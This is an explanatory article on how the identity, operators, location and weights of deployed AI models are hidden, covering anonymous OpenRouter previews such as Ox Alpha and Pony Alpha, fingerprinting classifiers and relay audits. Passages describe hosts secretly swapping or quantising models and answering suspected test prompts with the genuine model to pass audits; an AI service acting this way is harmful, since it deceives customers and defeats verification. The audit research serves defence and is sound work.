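# Hiding deployed AI models: their identity, operators, location and weights

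## What can be hidden about a deployed model, and from whom

A deployed AI model is one that is running and answering requests, whether for the public or inside a single organisation. Four facts about it can be hidden: which model it is, who operates it, where it runs, and where the copies of its weights are. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A bank may put its own name on a chat assistant and never tell customers whose model writes the answers. An army may admit that it uses a model but decline to say where the computers are.

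### How a model answers a request

Training produces files that hold the model's weights. To run the model, engineers load the weights into the memory of accelerators. These chips are built for the arithmetic that models need and sit in racks in a data centre. A large model fills several accelerators, and a busy service runs many such groups, each with its own copy of the model. Software on these machines receives requests at a network address called an endpoint. An API, the interface between programs, sets the format for requests. A tokenizer splits the text of each request into tokens (words or pieces of words), the accelerators compute a reply token by token, and the reply returns by the same route as the request.

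The organisation that trained a model, its developer, need not own any of these machines. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models, but Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also runs them for its own customers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Amazon is then the host, the company whose computers run the model. AWS's *Data protection* explains that when a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the developer's software into an account run by Amazon's own staff. Each developer has one such account in each Region, AWS's word for a cluster of data centres in one area. The developer cannot enter the account, so it cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts. Some developers let Amazon offer their models only if Amazon has people review what customers send, but according to AWS's *Data retention*, that review stays within Amazon and the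 developer does not receive the text.

Another company can sit between the customer and the host by running a relay, a service that passes requests on to models that others run. OpenRouter, one of the large relays, says it handles 100 trillion tokens a month across more than 60 hosts.

Suppose a travel agency puts a chat assistant on its website and a traveller asks how to change a flight. The agency's application adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the traveller does not see, perhaps to answer in the agency's name and discuss only travel. It sends the question and the instructions to the relay OpenRouter and asks for Llama 3.3, a model whose weights its developer, Meta, has published for anyone to download. Several companies may host copies of such a model. The agency can name the hosts it wants or exclude some. If it does neither, according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*,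 the relay chooses a host for each request by a weighted random draw, favouring hosts that have lately been cheap, fast and reliable. A second question in the same conversation tends to go to the same host while that host still has the earlier text in its cache. A new conversation may go to another company.

Four parties are involved in producing one answer about a flight: Meta as developer, the host selected in the draw, OpenRouter as relay, and the travel agency as operator, which decides what the running model is for and can stop it. The traveller sees the agency's name and perhaps nothing more. The agency knows which model it asked for but did not choose the machines. The host receives text from a relay and may never learn whose customer wrote it. Meta takes no part in the exchange and need not know it happened. One company can also fill every role, as when a developer runs its own chat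 application on its own computers. That company then holds all the facts and decides alone what to release.

### The four facts

*Identity* means which weights produce the replies. An observer may know the developer but not the model family, or the family but not the version. Even a full version name may not identify the exact weights, because hosts often round them to fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantisation. OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by quantisation level, which is useful because two hosts can sell differently rounded copies under one name.

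News reports often confuse the *operator* with the developer or the host. Someone can know which company's model a chatbot uses and which company's cloud it runs in without knowing who wrote its instructions or who could switch it off.

A model's *location* can mean its network endpoint or the building where it runs. The building may be far from where the network address appears to be, because a request can be forwarded after it reaches the endpoint. Amazon hosts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and tells customers where it runs with varying precision. Under the worldwide option, described in AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, any supported commercial Region in the world may process a request, and the customer pays about 10 per cent less than for processing within one geography. The Indian option, described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026), keeps requests inside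 the country, in Regions such as Mumbai and Hyderabad. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) names two Regions for its government cloud, US-West and US-East. The customer knows the model's name in all three cases, but none of the options identifies its location more precisely than the Region.

The *whereabouts of the weights* can differ from the place where the model runs, because copies can be stored without being run. There may be copies in a backup store, on a researcher's machine and in each host's storage. Amazon keeps an account for each developer in each Region, so one delivery can lead to copies in many places, none of which the developer can inspect. A thief may also hold a copy for months before running it, or never run it. Where a developer has published the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.3, their whereabouts are largely unimportant because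 anyone can store a copy anywhere.

Someone can know any one of these facts without knowing the others. A user who recognises a model's phrasing on an unsigned website learns which model it is, but not who runs the site or where. The bank's customer knows only the operator. People who live beside a data centre know its location but may not know whose models it runs. A technician who finds an unlabelled file of several hundred gigabytes on a backup server may have found a model's weights without being able to tell which model they belong to or whether anyone is using it. Mixed cases are more common. In August 2026 developers sent work to a model called Ox Alpha through a public listing on OpenRouter. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026) reported that nobody outside knew who had made the model or whose servers it ran on.

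These facts are separate, but knowing one can help an observer infer another. An observer who identifies a model's developer can look up which clouds the developer sells through and which of their Regions offer the model. Someone who wants to hide only a model's location may therefore have to hide its identity too.

### Who is looking

Engineers who design private communication systems usually start by asking whom they need to hide a fact from. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a document of the board that oversees the internet's technical standards, distinguishes attackers, who act without authorisation, from observers, who have at least tacit authorisation, often because the system could not work without them. The relay and the host in the travel agency's case are observers, and they learn a good deal by doing their jobs. Pfitzmann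 and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, use "attacker" for anyone who works against a protection goal, and add that the word carries no moral judgement, since the attacker's actions may be lawful and even admirable.

Permission alone is too coarse a test for AI models, because a spy and a reporter may both seek the same unpublished address, and the consequences differ greatly depending on which of them gets it. The outsiders who try to uncover facts about deployed models fall into three groups with different aims and tools.

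Adversaries are rivals, criminals and states. A rival wants to know what a competitor runs so that it can copy or undercut it. A criminal may want weights to sell, or free use of someone else's machines. A state may also want the weights, and may want to know which building to disable in a conflict. Their means include break-ins, bribes and recruited employees, and a state can also use intelligence services and, within its own borders, legal compulsion. Adversaries who succeed have good reason to keep quiet, so the public record understates how often they succeed, and a secret with no known breach may still have reached them.

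Journalists want an account they can publish and defend. They question the company, cultivate its employees, and read court filings, contracts and building permits, and some buy satellite pictures. They need only one good source for a single case, and a company that has refused to answer strangers for weeks may answer a newspaper. Researchers want a repeatable method with a known error rate. They send chosen prompts to a model and compare its replies with those of known models, or they scan the network for endpoints that respond. These researchers can often count thousands of exposed systems more easily than they can identify any one of them. Adversaries can also read what both groups publish, which is one reason their work is contentious.

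A measure that works against one group may do little against another. Removing the developer's name from a model's listing will hide the developer's identity from most casual users and may slow down a researcher, but it won't stop an employee from telling a reporter.

### Secrecy, anonymity and confidentiality

A company that "hides" its model may be using secrecy, anonymity or confidentiality. *Secrecy* means keeping a fact about the model from everyone outside the company. In its most complete form, which Cooper and colleagues call undetectability, outsiders cannot tell that there is anything to find out, as with a model that a laboratory runs only for its own staff and never mentions. *Anonymity* means that outsiders can see the model at work, and know that somebody made it and somebody runs it, but cannot identify them from a group of candidates. *Confidentiality* means that the organisation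 tells only chosen parties, such as a regulator or a large customer who has signed an agreement.

One release can involve more than one of these. In a stealth release, a public test of a model under a code name, the developer is anonymous to users, and the code name serves as a pseudonym. The relay that lists the model must at least know where to forward requests, so some facts are confidential between the relay and whoever supplies the model. Secrecy and confidentiality usually end suddenly, when somebody talks or breaks in. Anonymity can erode gradually even if nobody talks, because every reply the model gives is a possible clue.

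Privacy researchers measure this gradual loss of anonymity by the *anonymity set*, the candidates that a given observer cannot yet rule out. Pfitzmann and Hansen wrote about people who send messages, but the idea applies to models with little change. The size of the set depends on the observer, so users of an unnamed model may have dozens of candidates while the relay's staff have only one.

Suppose an observer thinks an unnamed model is equally likely to be any of 64 known models. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the model if each question halves the candidates. For N equally likely candidates this is log₂ N, so the observer starts with log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If a clue, such as how the model's tokenizer splits a rare word, fits only 4 of the 64, then log₂ 4 = 2 bits remain, and the clue has removed 4. A further clue that fits only two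 of those four removes one more bit, but a clue that fits all four removes none. Ten overlapping clues can therefore remove less uncertainty than two independent ones.

Candidates are rarely equally likely. The general measure, which Pfitzmann and Hansen take from Claude Shannon's information theory, is the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the observer gives to candidate i. Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal. If one of the 64 models has a probability of one half and the other 63 share the rest evenly, H falls from 6 bits to about 4. Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that high entropy can be falsely reassuring. If the example gains 960 more unlikely candidates and the favourite stays at one half, H rises back to about 6 bits, but an observer who names the favourite is still right half the time.

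Pfitzmann and Hansen also point out that an anonymity set normally only shrinks, because observers do not forget what they have learned. False information is an exception, since a planted clue can leave an observer less sure than before. In practice, it is also unclear exactly who belongs to the set. In the Ox Alpha case, *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha*, in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, listed five companies that people had guessed. That would give about 2.3 bits of uncertainty if the five were equally likely and nobody else could have made the model, but people who are guessing cannot be certain of either condition.

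### Kerckhoffs's principle

Measuring an observer's uncertainty in bits doesn't settle how far a defender should depend on it. Cryptographers have a rule about this that dates from January 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant the secrecy of the tables, codebooks and machines, which too many people handle for an army to keep them hidden through a campaign; the key still had to stay secret. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* gives the modern form, which is that security must rest on the choice of keys alone and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers, so he didn't address whether a model's name, operator or address is more like the key or the codebook.

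## Unnamed and disguised models, and how their names came out

A company can easily hide a model's name by showing a different name or none at all. Outsiders have a harder time identifying the model, and they need to decide what counts as a correct identification. For example, two hosts may run slightly different copies of one model, or a company may retrain another company's model and sell the result as its own.

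### When two models are the same

Strictly speaking, two services run the same model if their weights are identical, whatever names they use. On Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights, someone uploaded a model called Mudora and stated that its weights are identical to those of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The uploader also copied Zhipu's benchmark scores, reasoning that identical weights would earn identical scores. The uploader could have published the same files without disclosing their origin.

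Compression makes the question harder. The simplest form of quantisation rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size s, so w becomes s × round(w/s) and moves by at most s/2. A model with 320 billion weights takes up 640 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 160 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed copy fails the strict test because nearly every weight has changed, although nobody has trained it to do anything new. It seems most sensible to call it a rounded copy of the same model and to state the rounding with the name, since coarse rounding can make the replies worse. Customers can't rely on hosts to disclose the rounding. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) notes that customers have no technical means of confirming which model answers them, and that recent audits found a substantial fraction of commercial endpoints departing from the developer's reference weights.

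Fine-tuning deliberately changes a trained model's weights by continuing its training on new examples, which produces a derivative that behaves differently. According to Bloomberg's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base of roughly 700 billion weights as its predecessor. In Z.ai's own benchmark scores, the new version is well ahead of the old one, so it is reasonable to treat them as different models that share a base.

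A company's model may be derived from another company's model. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* examines 46 models from Nvidia's Nemotron family, 27 of which have documented ancestry in the weights of Qwen, a model family from Alibaba. A customer who asks whose model one of these is could fairly be told either Nvidia or Alibaba. Nemotron's ancestry is described in public documents, but a seller who renames a derivative and leaves out its ancestry misleads customers about who did the work, even though the new name is accurate.

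Some researchers would define a model's identity by its descent. Engineers start training by filling a model with random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called the seed. *SeedPrints* (2025) found that this random start leaves a trace that lasts through training and survives later changes to the weights. In its experiments, the trace distinguished Llama-type and Qwen-type models that had started from different seeds. By this standard, a base model and all its derivatives share one identity, which suits a dispute over who copied whom but is too coarse for a customer choosing between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

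Similarity between models is weaker evidence that one descends from another. Cisco's researchers identified the models most similar to each Nemotron model. For the Nemotrons built on Qwen weights, 28.1 per cent of these were Qwen models, compared with 14.9 per cent of the whole catalogue. The share was still 20.4 per cent for the Nemotrons that Nvidia had trained from its own weights. The researchers point out that shared designs, tokenizers or training data can also make models alike.

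A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a bank and a travel agency that both deploy Llama 3.3 run the same model, even if their assistants behave differently. Prompts still make a model harder to identify, because an operator can use one to tell the model what to call itself. In March 2026, users asked Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model on OpenRouter, who had created it. It replied, "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length," according to NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral*. An instruction not to name its creator could produce that reply, and so could training that never supplied the answer.

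### Ox Alpha, 20 to 26 August 2026

Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026 on both OpenRouter and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent (a program that lets a model read and edit a programmer's files). OpenRouter said in its listing that the provider was a third party that had chosen to remain anonymous, and that OpenRouter only passed requests on to that provider. The model was free and could take in about a million tokens at once.

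Developers' use of the model on OpenRouter peaked at more than 5 trillion tokens in one day, according to Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026). News Anyway (2026) put the six-day total at about 23 trillion, roughly 2.3 times that of the next largest launch in OpenRouter's history. Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, called the model very impressive, though Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter the day before the model appeared.

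Users also tried to work out who had made Ox Alpha. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, describes how they counted the tokens in a sentence, sent faulty settings to see the error messages, and compared replies with the model's randomness set to zero. In these tests Ox Alpha looked much like GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released on 14 August. But Ox Alpha also accepted images and video, which the public GLM-5.3 did not, so many people guessed that it was an unreleased variant of that model.

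A developer known as unclecode made a more systematic comparison with a tool called modelprint, which sends nine probes to an endpoint and compares the responses with those of known models. Riley (2026) reported in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine probes, including all four token counts. No other laboratory's best candidate matched more than two of those four counts. "Matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity," unclecode cautioned in the tool's documentation, since a laboratory can serve two different models with the same software.

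Other people drew a different conclusion from the tokenizer. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* relayed a claim that the model used OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer. That seemed odd for a Chinese model, and suspicion turned to Microsoft's forthcoming MAI 2. Some testers thought Xiaomi was more likely to be the developer. The Next Web reported that by the weekend, the analyst Andrew Curran thought people were "less sure of anything" than they had been the night before.

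Z.ai confirmed to Bloomberg on Wednesday 26 August that Ox Alpha was a new member of its GLM series. About five hours later, according to News Anyway, OpenRouter's catalogue listed the model as GLM-5.3-Flash, and Z.ai published the weights the same day. Z.ai said in its announcement, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, that the preview had run entirely on Chinese AI chips. It later reported total usage of 62 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and OpenCode and a cluster of more than 100,000 chips, but would not confirm who had supplied the chips, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*.

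The testers who favoured Z.ai had the right developer, but Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, not GLM-5.3. The matches did not prove that it was GLM-5.3, because a company can use the same tokenizer in two models that have little else in common. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* compares the new model with GLM-5.2, which shares its base with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion weights where GLM-5.2 has 744 billion, and it uses a different mechanism for relating the tokens in a text to one another.

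### Prompts and impersonators

According to OpenRouter's listing for Ox Alpha, the provider kept prompts and replies but did not use them for training. Riley found that OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous previews allowed training, evaluation and improvement, while OpenCode advertised that its unnamed provider kept nothing. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such terms, recorded that the 7 July version of OpenRouter's general terms, issued only weeks earlier, had added a reference to a separate licence for users of stealth models. Programmers could not tell from these statements whether their files would be kept or used for training, and they had no named company to ask.

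The provider's identity could be legally important to a customer. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, a register of organisations subject to export restrictions. An American firm that let staff try Ox Alpha in its first few days couldn't have checked the provider against that list.

Impersonators took advantage of Ox Alpha's developer being unnamed. Z.ai had released the model through an API and a coding tool but had no chat page for it, so others built chat pages that could pass for official ones. Netcraft, a security company, counted 80 new domains containing the model's name between 20 and 26 August. On the last morning, one of them was Google's top result for Ox Alpha. Another invited visitors to paste in an entire codebase. The sites stopped working when Z.ai claimed the model and the free listing closed, so Netcraft inferred that they had been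 passing visitors' text to the free service.

The figure of 80 counts registered domains, some of which may never have held a working site. Netcraft showed that the people who ran the chat pages could read whatever visitors typed, but not that they stole any of it. Its firmest point is that Z.ai couldn't get imitations taken down without giving up its anonymity, because hosts normally require a company to show that it owns the original before they remove an imitation.

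### How long other names held

Z.ai had done this before. On 6 February 2026 a model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and two days later a blogger published a test of its tokenizer. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) describes the full method, which uses the token count that an API returns with each reply. That count includes hidden text such as a system prompt, so the tester sends a short greeting, then the same greeting with one more word, and subtracts the first count from the second. If the counts are 2,014 and 2,018, the extra word took four tokens. The tester then runs tokenizers that developers have published on their own computer to see how many tokens each uses for the same word.

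Davedean tried 17 strings, including code, Russian and Chinese text, emoji, a long number and the special markers that different developers use to structure a conversation. A marker counts as one token in a tokenizer that contains it and as several in one that doesn't.

| Published tokenizer | Strings with the same count as Pony Alpha |
|---|---|
| GLM-4 (Z.ai) | 16 of 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 11 of 17 |
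| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 of 17 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 10 of 17 |

Only two of the 17 strings gave counts that fitted GLM-4 alone: the long number and a marker specific to GLM models. Six gave the same count in all four tokenizers, so they could not rule anyone out. With this much overlap, a tester using a few ordinary English strings could easily settle on the wrong company. Davedean took the one mismatch, an emoji string, as a sign of a newer version, which is a plausible explanation but was made after seeing the result. The four candidates also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which davedean thought unlikely because both had just released models. The test was good evidence that the model came from Z.ai, but identifying it as GLM-5 relied on reports that Z.ai was about to release that model.

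The guess was right. Taibo's *Insiders* (2026) reports that on 10 February a reporter also learned from informed sources that Pony Alpha was GLM-5. Kilo, the maker of a coding tool that offered the model at launch, had told its users that it could not name the laboratory. It later published the name in *The Secret is Out*, and Netcraft dates Z.ai's own announcement to the same month. By the time of Z.ai's announcement, the name had already reached the public through a test and a leak. Many users still guessed wrong, taking the model for Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek or Grok, according to Norman's summary of Z.ai's technical paper in *The Open-Source Model That Fooled Everyone*.

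People misidentified Hunter Alpha for longer. In March a Reddit user noted that the model's knowledge ended in May 2025, which fitted early reports about DeepSeek V4. Many others also suspected DeepSeek, though one user objected that the model was too weak. According to GeekPark, Xiaomi said that month that Hunter Alpha was an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro, but *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still linked it to DeepSeek in August. A knowledge cutoff is a poor clue to a model's developer because several laboratories may stop collecting data at about the same time.

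GeekPark gives a similar history for Elephant Alpha, which appeared in April and turned out to be Ling-2.6-flash, from Ant Group's Inclusion AI team. Owl Alpha has been free on OpenRouter since 28 April, according to fremodel's *Owl Alpha* (2026). It was still unattributed when Robo Rhythms' *Owl Alpha Review When Free Comes With a Speed Tax* (2026) assessed it. The review predicted that a well-known laboratory would eventually claim it, because Polaris Alpha had turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Sherlock Alpha to be xAI's Grok 4.1.

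HungerG appeared on the coding platforms OpenCode and Qoder but not on OpenRouter, and it rose into OpenCode's top three models by weekly calls. StepFun, a Shanghai company, has since claimed the model as its own. StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi, described it as an early test version of the forthcoming Step 5, according to City News Service's *StepFun Claims 'HungerG' Ahead of Flagship AI Model Launch*. Crouton Alpha, which OpenRouter's *Stealth* (2026) dates to 3 November, was still anonymous five days later.

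Where the dates of a model's appearance and its developer's disclosure are both known, the model's identity stayed unconfirmed for days or weeks, and it usually came out because the developer was ready to launch. These cases are a poor test of how long anonymity could last, since none of the companies was trying to stay hidden permanently. How much outsiders knew before the disclosure also varied. Testers named the right developer for Pony Alpha in two days and had a well-supported candidate for Ox Alpha within three, while many of Hunter Alpha's users guessed the wrong developer.

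A developer's claim to a model is stronger evidence than an outsider's match because the developer knows the answer, but someone else can falsely claim the model. Z.ai's claim to Ox Alpha had independent support from OpenRouter, which changed its listing to name the company. These claims don't establish whether the released weights are exactly those that ran in the test. OpenRouter labelled Pony Alpha an early test version of GLM-5, and Xiaomi and StepFun used similar words. An "early version" may differ from the release by anything from a few days' training to a substantial revision. Once a preview endpoint closes, outsiders can no longer compare the tested model with the released one.

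### Why developers withhold their names

Z.ai said it released Ox Alpha anonymously to test the model and collect feedback before the launch, according to NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*. Looking back on Quasar Alpha, an anonymous model from 2025, OpenRouter's co-founder Alex Atallah said he had wanted to see how people would use and judge a model without knowing who made it, GeekPark reports. Some users overlook mistakes in a famous company's model, and others won't try a model from a company they distrust. Anonymity also limits the damage if a model goes wrong in public, since its developer can withdraw it quietly.

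Anonymous releases also have a commercial motive, according to GeekPark. Programmers abroad have heard of many Chinese developers but never tried their models, and a free model with a mysterious code name attracts people who would have ignored a press release. Alibaba used the same approach in April with HappyHorse, a video model that appeared on a public ranking without a company name and reached first place. Alibaba acknowledged owning it within days. Developers also use the free period to collect evidence about whom to sell to and what to charge.

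Feedback on an unnamed model can still be biased or misleading. Once testers suspect who made it, the developer's reputation affects their judgements again, and most Ox Alpha testers suspected Z.ai within three days. Heavy use of a free model doesn't show that people would pay for it. Early scores were also unreliable. Ox Alpha solved about eight of ten tasks in one widely shared software test, but about 63 per cent in a larger community retest. The researcher Serafim Batzoglou needed 551 requests to get 87 usable answers on a reasoning test, and he couldn't tell whether the model or OpenRouter's connection to it was failing.

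In *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), published by the coding-tool company Roo Code, a member of the OpenRouter team recalls preparing an unreleased OpenAI model for a two-week trial. The team had about 24 hours to look for anything that could identify OpenAI. Companies format error messages differently and give replies identification codes with recognisable prefixes, so the engineers rewrote both. They could do less about the tokenizer or the way the model structured its requests to outside tools, and people on Twitter soon worked out the source from those features.

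The team had expected this. According to Roo Code, the team wanted to prevent careless leaks and discourage casual guessing for two weeks, so a secret known to a few specialists was good enough. OpenAI still controlled when it made the announcement, which was what mattered for its launch. A company that needed to hide the name for a year would also have had to change the tokenizer and the model's characteristic behavior, which are hard to change after training.

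### Names exposed by mistake

Unlike stealth releases, accidental leaks tend to come from the developer's own systems and reveal a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. Details of Anthropic's Mythos sat in a database that anyone could open, and Fortune reported the model's existence before Anthropic was ready, according to Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. Outsiders later got into the model itself through a separate failure of access control.

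Anthropic then made a second mistake and exposed source code from Claude Code, its coding tool. According to Miller, nearly 2,000 files containing more than 500,000 lines were open for about three hours. The code was for the program around the model, so a reader could not run Claude from it. But programmers write model names, settings and standing instructions into such code, and anyone who copied the files could study them later.

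OpenAI made a smaller slip, also reported in April 2026. The model menu in Codex, its coding product, briefly showed some paying customers entries meant for staff, including GPT-5.5, "oai-2.1", "arcanine" and several versions of "glacier-alpha". The mistake exposed no weights, but some developers tried GPT-5.5 before the entries disappeared.

Outsiders can learn less from names like these than it may seem. GPT-5.5 fits OpenAI's usual numbering, so readers could reasonably assume it was a coming product. "Arcanine" might have been a large new model, a small experiment or a second label for GPT-5.5. Laboratories train many versions they never release, and they rename others before launch. A code name in a menu or configuration file is good evidence that the developer has used the label, but the model it refers to remains unconfirmed until the developer releases or describes it.

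## Identifying a model from its outputs

The people who tried to identify Ox Alpha compared a few clues by hand. Researchers have turned such comparisons into repeatable tests with measured error rates.

The goal of a test depends on who runs it. A reporter investigating a chatbot whose model is undisclosed wants to know which known model writes the replies. A customer who pays a relay for GPT-5 wants to know whether the relay is really providing it. A rival may already know which model it is querying and want unpublished details, such as the number of weights. The customer can usually buy access to the genuine model from its developer and compare the two services, but the reporter must first guess which model to compare against.

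### Which known model is it?

A model's answer when asked its name is poor evidence of its identity. The weights contain no label for the model to look up, and an operator can dictate the answer through the system prompt, as may have happened with Hunter Alpha. A developer can also accidentally train a model to give the wrong name if the training text includes replies from someone else's model. Researchers therefore look for patterns in a model's outputs that an operator is less likely to control.

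Researchers often identify a model with a classifier, a program that sorts items into known categories. They collect replies from each candidate model and label them with the model's name. Software turns each conversation into a list of numbers, such as how often each word and each short run of letters occurs, how long the replies are and how much punctuation they contain. In training, the classifier learns a coefficient for every number and every candidate, so that the right model usually gets the highest weighted total. If one model begins a tenth of its replies with "Certainly" and the others almost never do, that word raises the model's total. The classifier adds up thousands of such habits, because a single one proves little.

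Later work often starts from LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented at a security conference in 2025. It sends eight prompts written to draw out distinctive replies and can tell 42 models apart. The prompts are fixed and some look odd, so a host that knows them can detect the test.

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, 2026) tried to identify models without using odd prompts. They had one small model hold ordinary conversations with other models on 70 topics, mostly customer support and negotiation, and collected 240,000 labelled transcripts. Their classifier identified the base model correctly 98 per cent of the time from a few turns of conversation. It could even distinguish OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which differ mainly in size, with 95 per cent accuracy.

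There were only six candidates, however, so random guessing would have been right about 17 per cent of the time. All six were small or inexpensive models: the two GPT-OSS models, Llama 3.1 8B, a 4-billion-weight Qwen, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The classifier can name only these six, so it would attribute a conversation with Claude to whichever of them came closest. The 98 per cent figure therefore applies only when the right answer is on the list, and a reporter with an unknown chatbot can't be sure that it is. White and colleagues also collected conversations from five airlines' public chat assistants, but they could not check whether any names were correct, because the airlines don't disclose their models.

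System prompts are harder to identify than models because there is no list of them. The classifier could tell two known system prompts apart 91 per cent of the time, but it needed about a thousand labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt. Operators rewrite their prompts too often for anyone to collect that many for each new version. White and colleagues therefore trained a second program to detect whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt, without identifying the model or the prompt. An investigator could use it to link two scam accounts to the same agent.

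They measured this program by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen matching pair higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1. On system prompts absent from its training, the program reached 0.768 from one pair of conversations and 0.943 when it combined 50 conversations per agent. It also had an AUC of 0.75 on three base models absent from its training, so matching, unlike naming, can work on unfamiliar models.

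The program also did well outside the laboratory. On the airline assistants, with company names and flight details removed, it reached an AUC of 0.927 when it had evidence from many conversations. On conversations with suspected scammers, it reached 0.96 at first, but this fell to 0.81 once the researchers removed messages that the scammers had repeated word for word. An AUC of 0.81 is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate together, but too weak to prove that one gang runs two accounts.

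Matching becomes less reliable when the base model changes as well. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) looks for copied system prompts by recording a prompt's effect on one model and searching for the same effect on another. In some combinations its AUC was 0.5 or lower, no better than guessing. Most of these failures came from three of its eight sets of tasks, including one that asks only whether a sentence is positive or negative, where a one-word answer shows little of a prompt's style.

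### Is it the model the customer paid for?

A relay or host that charges for an expensive model can save money by running a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines several ways of doing this without the customer noticing. The host can run a quantised copy, swap models on a random share of requests, or use the genuine model only for questions that look like a benchmark.

The customer can catch a simple swap by counting answers. Suppose the genuine model, asked to pick a number from 1 to 10, returns "7" half the time, while the suspect service returns it 30 per cent of the time. In 200 queries, the genuine model should return "7" about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. The suspect service returns it about 60 times, which is 5.7 standard deviations too few and would almost never happen by chance if the model were genuine.

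Now suppose the host swaps only a fifth of requests. The share of sevens becomes 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4. If π is the share of requests swapped, Δ the gap under a full swap and σ the standard deviation of a single answer (here 0.5), the number of queries needed for a gap of z standard deviations is

n = (zσ / πΔ)².

To detect a swap at three standard deviations, a customer needs about 56 queries if the host swaps every request, about 1,400 if it swaps one fifth of them, and 22,500 if it swaps one in twenty. About half of the tests at each size would fall short of three standard deviations by chance, so a careful auditor would send more queries.

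A relay audit from October 2026 works in much the same way. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use five questions, two in Chinese and three in English, that each ask a service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. They first put each question to the genuine model 1,000 times and store the results. To audit a suspect service, they then ask it each question 50 times, for 250 requests in total.

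For each question they calculate Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all possible answers. In the example with the sevens, the auditor expected 100 sevens and 100 other answers but got 60 and 140, so the statistic is 1,600/100 + 1,600/100 = 32, the square of 5.7. They turn each statistic into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two services behave alike. They then combine the five p-values, giving most weight to the smallest, so that they can detect a swap even if only one question reveals it.

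Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from 10 families, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, by substituting each for every other. They found strong evidence of a swap in nearly all of the 240 combinations. The evidence was weakest when Tencent's Hy3 replaced GLM-5.3, but even then the average result was well apart from those of honest services. For the four models in their cost analysis, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. An auditor can also use the same stored answers to identify the substitute. In simulations where the right model was among 15 candidates, five answers to each question were enough to identify it 98 per cent of the time.

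If the developer has published the weights, an auditor can compare the service with a genuine copy of the model on their own computer, as in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). The auditor sends a prompt to the service once and collects, for example, 99 replies to it from the genuine copy. The auditor then ranks all 100 replies by how predictable their words are under the genuine model. If the service runs the same model, its reply is another sample from that model, so it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. Over several hundred prompts, the places should spread evenly. A weaker model tends to produce words that are unlikely under the genuine model, so its replies cluster at one end of the ranking.

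The method detected several kinds of substitution, including the use of quantised copies. But customers cannot use it for GPT-5 or Claude because their weights are not public, and it was not tested against a host that knew about the test and used the genuine model to answer any prompt it suspected was part of it.

### The shadow-API study

The largest body of evidence about real services comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of shadow APIs. These services resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell, without documenting where they send the requests. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. No one could verify who owned 15 of them.

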